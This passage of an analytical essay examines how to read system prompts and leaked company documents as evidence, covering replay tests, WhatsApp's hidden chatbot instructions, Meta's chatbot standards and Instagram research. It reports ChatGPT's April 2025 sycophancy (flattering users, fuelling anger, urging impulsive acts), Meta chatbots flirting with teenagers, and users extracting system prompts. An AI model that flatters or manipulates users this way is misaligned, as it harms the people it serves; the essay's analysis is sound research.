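| API with the line | 30 of 200 | 15% | 2.5 points |
| API without the line | 120 of 200 | 60% | 3.5 points |

Adding the line lowered the share by 45 points. The standard error of that difference is 4.3 (the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37 to 53 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large. The tester changed only that line, so the line caused the drop in the API.

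The product's share, 12%, is three points below that of the API with the line, with a standard error of 3.4, so the true difference could be zero or nearly ten points. The product is 48 points below the API without the line. The line would therefore be enough to explain why the product seldom mentions X, but it may not be the actual reason, because a filter that deletes X from most answers could also produce a share of 12%.

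The calculation treats the three sets of answers as independent. Because the questions are the same in each set, the tester could also compare the answers question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. But if the 200 questions are really 20 questions in slightly different words, the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

Other results would lead to different conclusions:

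| Product | API with the line | API without the line | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 15% | 60% | The line can account for the product's behaviour |
| 12% | 13% | 14% | The model seldom mentions X anyway, and the line adds little |
| 58% | 15% | 60% | The line works but is not in force in the product |
| 12% | 57% | 60% | The model largely ignores the line, and something else keeps X out of the product's answers |

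A test of this size can't prove that a line has no effect. When the two rates are 13% and 14%, the true reduction could still be almost eight points. Even in the top row, where the line clearly works, the product mentions X in about one answer in eight, so it would be wrong to report that it never does.

### What can break the test

The API may serve a different model version from the product, since companies often update both silently, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. Querying both at the same time helps, but only the company can confirm that the versions match.

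The product also has layers that the tester can't see or copy. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a large-scale replay test in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the chat interface and the API. They asked each question five times, opened a fresh browser profile for each round, switched off personalisation, and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average.

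A further test gave the API the system prompts that circulate publicly for five of the seven products. The average gap between the API and the chat interfaces, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4, and 22 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant difference, so these prompts don't seem to explain the gap. They did make the API less consistent, closer to the chat interfaces. Repeated answers agreed 97.2% of the time without the prompts, 95.4% with them, and 94.8% in the interfaces.

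Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining gap comes from incomplete or outdated prompts, different model versions or other layers, so a replay that doesn't match the product doesn't prove that the captured prompt is false. Their results also give a rough sense of how large a mismatch can be. The largest of their 63 gaps was 28.4 points, on a test that presented a personal dispute from each side in turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times in 56% of cases through the chat interface and in 27% through the API. The gap between the invented shop's product and the API without the line was much larger, at 48 points, although it measured mentions of a rival.

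Questions about shopping may be especially sensitive to the interface. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared the sources that chatbots cite when recommending products. ChatGPT's chat interface drew mainly on editorial and review sites, whereas its API drew more on manufacturers and brands. According to the paper, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, since the two also differ in model configuration. A shop's assistant with web search may mention X only because X appeared in a search result, so the tester needs the same search settings in every condition.

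Filters can distort the count of answers with and without X. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) excluded 340 of its 4,527 test prompts for Claude 4.7 Opus because Anthropic's filter rejected them before the model saw them. A tester who counted such rejections as answers without X would wrongly attribute the filter's effect to the instruction.

Small differences in wording matter too. McCauley and colleagues compared plain rules with versions that added, among other things, an order to ignore attempts to override them. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Replaying a paraphrased extraction may therefore misstate the size of an instruction's effect, even if the paraphrase has the right meaning.

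Finally, answers vary from one attempt to the next. Repeating each question shows how much, but repeats add less information than new questions do. If the tester asks 200 questions five times each, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, then:

effective number of answers = 1,000 / (1 + 4ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 238 independent ones. The tester would learn far more from asking 1,000 different questions.

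### ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025

A product can change a lot because of something that isn't in its prompt. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiments that separated the effects of the changes.

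OpenAI's first remedy was to edit the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday the company began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who had only the prompt would have been misled in different ways on different dates.

A copy of ChatGPT's prompt from Saturday 26 April would not have explained the flattery, since OpenAI mentions no edit to the prompt before Sunday night. If the text matched an older copy, a reader might have concluded that ChatGPT had not changed, at the very time it had changed most. A reader looking for the cause in the prompt might have blamed a harmless phrase about being friendly.

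An instruction against a habit is often a sign that the model has it, as with the line about goblins in the Codex prompt. Monday's copy of ChatGPT's system prompt contained new wording meant to reduce sycophancy, which OpenAI had added because ChatGPT flattered people so much. A reader with only that copy might have taken the wording as a sign that ChatGPT didn't flatter people.

Other company documents would have been no better as evidence of how the product behaved. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Even a genuine leaked summary of the test scores would have pointed to a successful update.

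If OpenAI is right that Sunday's prompt edit removed much of the harm, a few lines of text partly suppressed behaviour that training had produced. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to both training and system prompts. A written document can also shape a model through training, as the "soul document" did, and editing a prompt doesn't remove what a model has already learned. By contrast, xAI and Musk stressed different causes for Grok's July 2025 episode.

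A replay test on that Saturday would have given the tester good reason to suspect the model, rather than the prompt, as the source of the flattery. If the API still served an older GPT-4o, the product would have flattered users much more than the API did with the same prompt. If the API served the updated model, it would probably have flattered them whichever line of the prompt the tester removed.

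## What a document shows about a company's knowledge and intent

A replay test can show that the line "Do not mention X" stopped the shop's assistant from naming X, but not why the shop added the line. People in a company often know different things and want different outcomes, so anyone who claims that "the company knew" or "the company wanted this" has to specify which people they mean.

### Four meanings of "the company knew"

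A claim that a company knew or intended something can mean that one employee wrote it, that a team adopted it, that leaders approved it, or that the company acted on it, and each of these needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One employee wrote it | An authentic text, and a reason to think the named person wrote it | Whether anyone else read it or agreed |
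| A team adopted it | A procedure, ticket or training guide that treats it as settled | Whether managers knew |
| Leaders approved it | A signature, decision email or minutes, and a sign that they saw the relevant passage | Whether anyone carried it out |
| The firm acted on it | A live prompt, a changed feature or a new budget | Why it did so |

A company can act without its leaders' approval. xAI said this happened in February 2025, when an employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone. Leaders can also approve a plan that nobody carries out.

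The New Mexico papers show how easily what a company's staff knew can be confused with what its chief executive knew. According to Reuters, Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. That could be true even if the warnings never reached him. To show that he knew, the state would need something like a warning addressed to him, or minutes of a meeting where someone raised it.

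The Western Journal, a conservative news site relaying a report by The Guardian, quotes objections from two senior Meta employees. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that a product creating under-age romantic companions for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, global head of safety, wanted to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors". These messages are good evidence of what Sinha and Davis thought about adults creating companions that pose as children. But the decision Reuters describes concerns children's own access to companions, and the messages don't show that either of them warned Meta about that.

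A summary of a February 2024 meeting is more direct evidence about Zuckerberg. It records his belief that the company should frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". But someone else wrote the summary, and the quoted part is about how to present a policy, so it doesn't show which warnings he had heard.

A document can also show that a company knew about a harm without showing that the company hid it. When the New Mexico case reached a jury in February 2026, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff argued that the company had repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," Huff said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Under this defence, emails showing that staff knew of the risks prove something Meta doesn't dispute. The state's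 best reply would be to compare what staff knew with what the company told the public, as Supran and Oreskes did for ExxonMobil, because a general warning that some harmful content gets through may leave out much of what staff knew about a particular product.

### Tests from process tracing

Political scientists have a similar problem when they explain a single event, such as a government's decision to go to war, from incomplete records. They call their method process tracing. In a 1997 handbook, *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by how certain a researcher would be to find it if an explanation were true, and how hard it would be to account for if the explanation were false.

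One explanation for the line is that the shop's managers wanted to keep customers away from X. For this to be true, they must have known that X sold similar goods. Van Evera called this kind of requirement a hoop test, because an explanation has to jump through it to survive. The explanation is wrong if the managers had never heard of X. Evidence that they had heard of X would support it only slightly, since managers who added the line for a different reason would probably have known about X too.

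An email saying "customers keep leaving for X, so stop the assistant naming it" would be strong evidence that the company gave the instruction to keep customers, because hardly anyone would write it unless that were true. But the absence of such an email proves little, because the managers could have agreed on the instruction in conversation.

Most evidence is a "straw in the wind", which fits one explanation slightly better than another. The line "Do not mention X" is an example. It would be somewhat more likely if managers feared competition, but lawyers worried about trademarks might write the same words. Doubly decisive evidence, Van Evera's fourth kind, is certain to exist if the explanation is true and very unlikely to exist if it is false, but company archives rarely contain any.

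David Collier's 2011 article *Understanding Process Tracing* restated the tests in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. An explanation must pass a hoop test to be accepted, but passing is not enough to accept it. Passing a smoking-gun test is enough, though an explanation that fails one may still be accepted.

Hoop tests need particular care with company documents, because they work only if researchers would have seen the evidence had it existed. Managers may have known about something even if no email shows it, since the company may have deleted the relevant emails or withheld them as privileged.

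### Putting numbers on the evidence

The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), argued for expressing these judgements as probabilities. Their method uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table gives invented likelihoods for each of Van Evera's tests.

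| Test | Chance if true | Chance if false | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Even if the managers wanted to hide X, there is only a 20% chance that someone put it in a memo. Such a memo would be a smoking gun because it would be 20 times less likely if they did not want to hide X. The line in the prompt is much easier to find, but it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Fairfield and Charman express such ratios in decibels, the logarithmic scale engineers use for sound. The line is worth about 1.8 decibels and the memo about 13.

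If the odds that the managers wanted to hide X start even, the line alone would raise the probability to 60%, and the memo alone to about 95%. If their likelihood ratios, 1.5 and 20, can be multiplied, the two together would raise the odds to 30 to 1, or about 97%.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid if, under each explanation, finding the line doesn't change the chance of finding the memo. That might be roughly true if the memo came from the shop's advertising team and concerned a different product. It would be false if the memo asked an engineer to add the line, because the line would then follow from the memo whatever the motive. In that case, if the memo's likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.01 were estimated without knowing about the line, the memo and the line together would shift the odds by a factor of only 20.

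In general, the second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence as given. Suppose the manager who wrote the memo sent a similar one the next day. The first memo makes a second more likely, with a probability of perhaps 50% if the explanation is true and 25% if it is false, so the second memo only doubles the odds. Together the two memos multiply the odds by 40, rather than the 400 you would get by treating them as independent.

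The ratio of 20 also assumes that nobody searched a large number of documents to find the memo. Suppose a plaintiff's lawyers search the mailboxes of 100 employees and publish the worst message. If each mailbox has a 1% chance of containing such a memo for innocent reasons, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company had the motive and each mailbox has a 20% chance, the lawyers are almost certain to find one. Finding at least one memo therefore has a ratio of only about 1.6. Learning how many mailboxes contained one would restore most of the lost information, since we would expect about one if the reasons were innocent and about 20 if the company had the motive.

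Nobody can measure likelihoods like these for a real company, and errors in the smallest ones change the ratio most. If a manager with innocent motives would write the memo 10% of the time instead of 1%, the ratio falls from 20 to 2. The method is still useful because it makes people estimate how probable the evidence would be if they were wrong.

### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026, headlines reported that WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had secretly told its support chatbot not to mention privacy regulators. Dan Saltman, who runs the data-deletion company Redact, had found the instructions on 8 October in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where readers couldn't see them. He then checked all 545 pages that the help centre links to and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

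Most of the blocks were routine, but two stood out. One covered people who can't delete their account because they have lost their phone or number. It instructed the chatbot to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States, and then included the line "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete accounts manually or that the user try another phone with an active number.

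The other applied when a user mentioned lawyers, lawsuits or courts. It told the chatbot not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, not to say whether WhatsApp was liable, and not to refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly".

The claim that WhatsApp told its assistant not to mention privacy complaints is broader than what these instructions covered. Neither block would have applied to a user with a working phone who asked how to complain about WhatsApp's use of their data and did not mention a lawyer.

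The text is almost certainly genuine. The Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from 9 October contains the instruction, and WhatsApp confirmed that the blocks were for its chatbot and said a bug had exposed them. WhatsApp had written them into 80 pages in a format made for a language model, so at least one team had adopted the practice. But nothing published shows that senior managers approved the two sensitive blocks, and according to Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, Redact did not test how the chatbot behaved.

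WhatsApp may have wanted fewer complaints to regulators. Its lawyers may have wanted to stop a chatbot from making statements that could be used against the company in court. Or staff may have been correcting wrong answers, for example if the chatbot had been telling people that a regulator could delete their account.

The block about lawyers fits legal caution best. It barred the chatbot from asserting that WhatsApp was responsible for damages, but also from asserting that it wasn't, and from defending the company at all. Someone who only wanted to discourage complaints would have had no reason to forbid that defence. The block also included advice that users consult a qualified legal professional, which a company trying to keep them from acting would be unlikely to give.

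WhatsApp's explanation matches this block. Its spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, told WIRED that the company wanted its support chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

That explanation is much weaker for the block about deletion, which applied to people who hadn't mentioned a legal dispute. As Cornelißen points out, telling someone that a regulator exists isn't legal advice. WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and explains the right to complain.

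The company may have written part of the deletion block to correct false answers. The ban on offering manual deletion looks like such a correction, since a support chatbot could easily invent that service. Another hidden instruction also looks like a correction. According to Fonseca (2026), in *Chatbot do WhatsApp tinha ordens secretas*, it told the chatbot to treat a sentence about deaf or hard-of-hearing users as background about the person, not as a request for support. An engineer would probably write that after seeing the chatbot mistake such a sentence for a request.

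But the advice to contact a regulator would often have been correct. Staff could have fixed a false claim about what regulators can do by forbidding only that claim, yet they forbade the recommendation altogether. This somewhat favours concealment, though people who write instructions for chatbots often use broad bans because they are simpler. A reader might reasonably put the chance of such a sentence at 0.6 if the aim was concealment and 0.4 if it was correction, which makes it weak evidence of concealment.

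Several facts in the coverage barely help to choose between the explanations. WhatsApp removed the blocks after WIRED asked about them, but an embarrassed company would do that whatever its reason for adding them. The European privacy policy names the regulator, but the law requires it to. Redact found no such blocks on 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages. This is only slight evidence against a policy covering all of Meta, because the WhatsApp text became visible through a bug, and the other products' instructions could be stored where outsiders can't see them.

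WhatsApp could easily produce better evidence. If it edits these instructions as other companies edit code, a record should show who added the sentence, when, and in response to what. If earlier chats show that the chatbot never recommended the wrong regulator, the explanation that the sentence was a correction fails a hoop test. A message asking for the ban because too many users were complaining to the Irish regulator would be a smoking gun for concealment. A request from lawyers soon after someone sued would support the explanation of legal caution. But WhatsApp did not say how long the text had been on the pages, so outsiders can't match it to any lawsuit.

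A ban can also have mixed motives. A lawyer may ask for it out of caution, and a manager may welcome it because it reduces complaints. The method assumes that the explanations exclude each other, so a mixed motive has to be a separate explanation with its own likelihoods. Otherwise, evidence of caution would wrongly count as evidence against concealment.

People can draw conclusions about the instruction's effect without knowing the motive. If the chatbot followed the instruction, it did not tell locked-out users in Europe about a right they had. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, makes this point about both blocks and notes that the same rights appear in WhatsApp's own policy.

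### Who approved Meta's chatbot standards

Unlike the WhatsApp text, Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025, came with a list of who had approved it. Staff and contractors used the 200-plus-page document to judge which chatbot answers were acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, describes what the document permitted.

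Chatbots were allowed to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and compliment their looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, as an exception to a ban on hate speech. They could also write false stories about real people if they added a disclaimer. They could generate images of adults being punched but not killed.

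According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed the passages allowing romantic role-play with children, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone conceded that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently, and said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to share the updated version.

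"Erroneous" could mean that someone inserted the passages by mistake, or that the company now regrets a decision it made. The approval list makes the first meaning less likely, but by how much depends on how carefully the approvers read. Suppose three reviewers each had a 50% chance of reading the passage about children, and a reviewer who read it and disapproved would have objected 90% of the time. A passage that all three would have found unacceptable then had this chance of surviving:

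(1 − 0.5 × 0.9)³ = 0.55³ ≈ 0.17

A passage that all the reviewers found acceptable would certainly have survived, so a passage's survival multiplies the odds that they found it acceptable by about 6. If each reviewer read only one page in ten, a passage they all found unacceptable would have a 0.91³, or 75%, chance of surviving, and survival would multiply the odds by only about 1.3. A department's signature on a 200-page document is therefore strong evidence that the department accepted the document, but weaker evidence that it accepted any one example.

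Other features of the text make an accident less likely. The limit at age 13 means someone had thought about where to draw the line. Staff also illustrated the rules with sample answers, including one addressed to an eight-year-old. A rule with a boundary and examples on both sides looks more like a decision by whoever drafted it than a single stray sentence would.

Even so, the standards show what staff were prepared to tolerate from a chatbot, but they don't show that anyone at Meta wanted chatbots to flirt with children. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. The better evidence that the company acted on them comes from the Wall Street Journal, which had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers.

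The passages that Meta kept are easier to interpret than those it removed. Before August 2025, a senior manager could plausibly have been unaware of an example deep in a long document. After that, Meta had read Reuters' questions and still left some of the flagged passages in place, so ignorance no longer explains why they remained.

Two US senators asked about the approvals. Markey wrote to Meta that it was "inexplicable" that the passage on children got through, given that staff had reportedly reviewed and approved it. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of the standards by 19 September 2025 and said his subcommittee intended to learn who approved the policies and how long they applied. A full set of versions would show when the passage first appeared and how many rounds of approval it survived. A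 mistake would be a reasonable explanation if the passage appeared in one version shortly before the leak, but not if it survived several reviews by different people.

### Instagram's research on teenage girls

When a document reports a finding, approval matters less, because the first question is whether the finding was true. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published stories based on documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook (now Meta). One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen told the Senate that Facebook's products harm children and that the documents showed it.

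Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), replied for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. She argued that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than worse. Body image was the exception. On 29 September Facebook published two slide decks with a note beside almost every slide. According to TechYes' *This is Facebook’s internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*, this was minutes after the Journal gave Facebook an hour's notice that it would publish them. The Journal then released both decks and four other documents.

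Facebook's notes include details that change how the most quoted figures should be read.

| What the slides or stories reported | How many people it came from | Whom it described |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram worsens body image for one in three teenage girls | Fewer than 150 girls in six countries | Girls who had reported body image problems in the past 30 days |
| 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram | 16 respondents, out of about 2,600 surveyed | A subset that left out everyone who said none of their problems had started on Instagram |
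| Teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression | 40 people in focus groups and interviews | Users recruited because they had struggled with such problems |

The 16 respondents are about 0.6% of everyone surveyed. According to Facebook, excluding people who blamed Instagram for none of their problems was enough to double the estimates.

The body image figure is imprecise even for the girls it describes. Among those with body image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better, 45.5% said it made no difference, and the remaining 32.5% said it made them feel worse. If 150 girls had answered, the standard error would be √(0.325 × 0.675 / 150), or 3.8 points, giving a 95% interval of about 25% to 40%. The gap between "worse" and "better" is 10.5 points with a standard error of 6, so it could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because there were fewer than 150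 girls and they were not a random sample.

The same weaknesses affect Facebook's defence. Facebook wrote in its notes that the method was unfit to estimate any link between Instagram and mental health, and that some of the differences between "better" and "worse" were not statistically significant. If so, the survey can't establish either that Instagram helps lonely girls or that it harms insecure ones. Raychoudhury also wrote that American and British teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say that Instagram improved how they felt about their lives than that it worsened it. The American numbers in the footnote are 346 and 137, a ratio of 2.5.

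Outside researchers doubted that surveys of this kind could show harm. In NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), the psychologist Candice Odgers said that most teenagers, if asked, say phones harm them, because adults and the media have told them so. Her study of 2,100 participants found little or no connection between measured use and distress. If girls would blame Instagram whether or not it harmed them, their answers have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, said that in one of her surveys, 43% of respondents felt better after using social media when depressed or stressed, and 17% felt worse. NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its financial supporters and that the reporter's husband had taken a job there, in an unrelated division.

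The slides therefore support the claim that researchers at Instagram found that a substantial share of girls with body image problems blamed the app, and that they told colleagues so in October and November 2019. The claim that Facebook knew Instagram harms teenage girls goes too far, because the research could not establish that it does. Staff can still suspect a harm, though, and a company with reason to suspect one may have a duty to investigate. Fitton (2022) notes that state attorneys opened an investigation into Meta in November 2021 on the basis that it had knowingly failed to address Instagram's effects on young people.

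Facebook's notes are reliable on sample sizes, since anyone with the survey data could check them and a false figure would have been risky to publish during a Senate inquiry. They are weak evidence of how staff understood the slides two years earlier. Facebook wrote that researchers usually presented such slides live, to teams who understood the limitations. But it also called the researchers' causal wording "myopic" and contradicted the objectives printed on their slides. If the researchers wrote in causal terms, some of their audience probably thought in causal terms too. Notes from the 2019 presentations would help settle this, especially if they record someone explaining the limits. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* described some of Facebook's notes as attempts to downplay the findings.

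Facebook acted on at least some of its research. According to its notes, the team concluded that body image and social comparison were important issues for users, and this was shaping its product plans. A Shorenstein Center review of Facebook's internal studies describes Project Daisy, which let users hide like counts. The company introduced it in November 2019 to reduce teenagers' stress about how many likes their posts received. The internal documents also suggest that the project was meant to improve the company's reputation. Quoting only the passages about stress or only those about reputation would make the company look either caring or cynical. Both motives can be real, and the documents don't show whether either alone would have led to the project.

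### The historians whom tobacco companies hired

Selective reading can just as easily make a company look innocent as guilty. From the 1980s, American cigarette makers defended themselves against smokers' lawsuits partly by arguing that the public had always known the risks. In one case the defence proposed telling the jury that manufacturers need not warn consumers of what they already know. The companies' lawyers hired historians to testify that the public had known. A later analysis of 18 of these historians in 27 trials found that they described newspapers, schools and churches as constantly warning people that cigarettes were deadly and addictive.

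The lawyers had done much of the searching. In 1984 the industry's law firms formed a committee that collected warnings about smoking from newspapers, school materials, novels and popular songs, and gave them to the historians. Some of the warnings came from the files of a tobacco trade association, and in 1985 the lawyers decided to remove the association's markings from the copies so that opponents could not trace them.

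They were just as careful about what to leave out. They cancelled a survey of smoking in films, fearing it would help plaintiffs argue that cigarette companies had paid actors to smoke. They also dropped Robert Sobel, their only consultant who had published a book on the history of cigarettes. They considered Sobel their best-prepared witness, but some of the book's findings conflicted with the defence.

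The historians reasonably used newspapers to learn what the public had heard, but they ignored the tobacco companies' own records, including those of the campaign to make people doubt the evidence about smoking. One historian dated common knowledge of the dangers to 1953–54, exactly when the companies began that campaign. The companies' files show that people were being told two opposite things at once, so a reader would have to ask which they believed.

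They also blurred a distinction like the one between what an employee wrote in a memo and what the company knew. Several defined "common knowledge" as information that had circulated widely, whether or not people believed it. A warning in a newspaper shows that an editor printed it, but not that smokers read it, believed it or still remembered it decades later.

Adding more clippings doesn't solve this. Suppose each warning is 10% more likely to appear in a newspaper if the public understood the danger than if it didn't. Multiplying the ratios for 100 warnings gives 1.1¹⁰⁰, a combined ratio of nearly 14,000 to 1. That is valid only if the clippings are independent of one another under both explanations. But newspapers reprint the same agency stories and report the same scientific studies. Lawyers also chose these clippings because they contained warnings, so we would expect the hundredth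 to contain one too, whatever smokers believed.

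## Legal and ethical limits on using leaked and extracted material

The historians who testified for tobacco companies left the companies' own files out of their research. Other scholars avoid leaked documents because somebody took them without permission or because they fear a lawsuit. These reasons are better, but they also affect which documents researchers collect, what they quote, and whether anyone can check their work.

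### Arguments for and against

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) covers data that someone obtained by exploiting a weakness in a computer system, data that the owner disclosed by accident, and data that a person with access leaked. For example, Anthropic exposed its Claude Code source by accident, and Frances Haugen leaked Facebook files she had access to as an employee. Courts have had to consider whether getting a chatbot to state its system prompt counts as exploiting a weakness.

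Researchers who use such material usually argue that the public interest outweighs the wrong of the leak. The Brown & Williamson papers, for example, showed that tobacco companies had privately recognised nicotine as addictive decades earlier. But the people who weigh the benefit are often the ones who want to use the documents. Thomas and colleagues note that researchers are biased judges of their own ethics, which is one reason universities have ethics boards, which review projects before they start. The public interest also has to justify using each page. If Merrell Williams's box had also contained a colleague's medical record, the public interest in a memo on addiction would not have justified publishing that record.

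The size of the benefit depends on how good the evidence is. Boustead and Herr (2020) advise political scientists who use leaked data to find out how it leaked, whether the leaker had a reason to alter it, and whether the release was selective. On this view, skipping those checks is an ethical problem as well as a technical one, because a leak that can't support the conclusion has little benefit to weigh against the harm.

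Using text that is already public can still add harm, contrary to a second argument for using leaks. In 2015, hackers released data about users of the dating site Ashley Madison, many of whom were looking for affairs. *Ethical conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that people then used the files to expose users, which led to broken relationships, imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality, and suicides. The people who searched and publicised the data did much of the damage.

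The argument is much stronger for system prompts, which describe products and rarely mention anyone. A research paper brings few new readers to a prompt that is already in a popular GitHub collection. The exceptions are extracted prompts that still contain the name and city of the user who captured them.

Opponents argue that using stolen material rewards theft. Whether it does depends on whether the person who took the documents wants what the researcher provides. A thief after money gains nothing from a journal article written 20 years later. But the hackers who doctored David Satter's files wanted people to cite the files, so a news agency that did so helped the hackers. Volunteers who extract prompts also want readers, so citing their collections probably encourages more extraction. Whether that is bad depends on whether extraction is wrong.

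Nazi medical experiments often come up in this debate, but they are a poor comparison for leaked company memos. Some doctors refuse to use the results of those experiments under any circumstances because prisoners suffered to produce them. A company writes its memos for its own purposes, and a leak harms mainly the company.

Finally, supporters say that refusing leaked material leaves the record to the company. This argument is good only where the company is the only other source, and researchers should have to show that it is. Other sources often exist. Two researchers studying the crowdfunding site Patreon decided against using a hacked copy of its database because they could collect similar data from the public site, writing that "we want this data but we don't need it". Researchers can similarly study court exhibits or published prompts, or test a product's behaviour. But in February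 2025 xAI published no prompts, and the public learned of Grok's instruction about Elon Musk and Donald Trump only because users got Grok to display it.

### Three sets of conditions

Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who work on the ethics of technology and medicine in Switzerland, set the strictest conditions. Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, treat such research as problematic even where it is legal, and allow it only as an exception. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) lists their six requirements:

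- The researchers could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
- The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
- Identifiable people have given informed consent or, if that is impossible, the risk is minimal and the benefit obvious.
- The researchers keep a record of how and where they obtained the data.
- They say what they did to protect people's privacy.
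- An ethics board approves the project.

Thomas and colleagues and Boustead and Herr cover much of the same ground but differ on several points.

| Question | Thomas and colleagues | Boustead and Herr | Ienca and Vayena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Weigh the harms, benefits and safeguards of each project | Apply existing US research rules with extra scrutiny | Unacceptable unless the project earns an exception |
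| Must the data be irreplaceable? | Necessity can justify use if the benefit is sufficient and the work adds no harm | Not a separate condition | Yes |
| When does an ethics board review it? | Whenever the research could harm people | The board decides, and should lean towards review | Always |
| What if a law stands in the way? | Illegal research can occasionally be ethical if researchers are open and accept the consequences | Find out which laws the leak broke and justify the use in that light | Legality alone does not make the research ethical |

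Requiring data to be irreplaceable causes a problem for studies of system prompts. A strict reading of Ienca and Vayena might rule out an extracted copy of a prompt that Anthropic publishes, because the published version could replace it. But researchers need both versions to test how accurate extractions are. The requirement works better if it applies to the comparison between them as a whole.

Ienca and Vayena's requirements are for hacked data, which they define as data obtained through illicit access to a computer. The requirements might not apply to the files Haugen copied from Facebook, which were leaked but arguably not hacked, because she had permission to open them. Thomas and colleagues' definition does cover her files.

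All three frameworks were written mainly to protect people whose data appears in a leak. Thomas and colleagues point out that ethical review generally considers harm to people and the environment but not to companies. They add that openness about companies may bring extra public benefit by checking their power. A university board might therefore have little to review in a study of system prompts but a lot in a study of staff messages, even if the company objects more strongly to the study of system prompts.

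Waldek and colleagues applied the six requirements to a project on violent far-right extremism. They wanted to use hacked data that included more than 40 million posts from Gab and over 1,500 user accounts from Iron March. Fully meeting the consent requirement would have exposed users, because the team would have had to identify them, breaching its duties under Australian privacy law. Contacting users might also have distressed those who had left the movement or provoked others to harass the researchers. The team promised to study patterns instead of individuals, and Victoria University in Melbourne approved the project.

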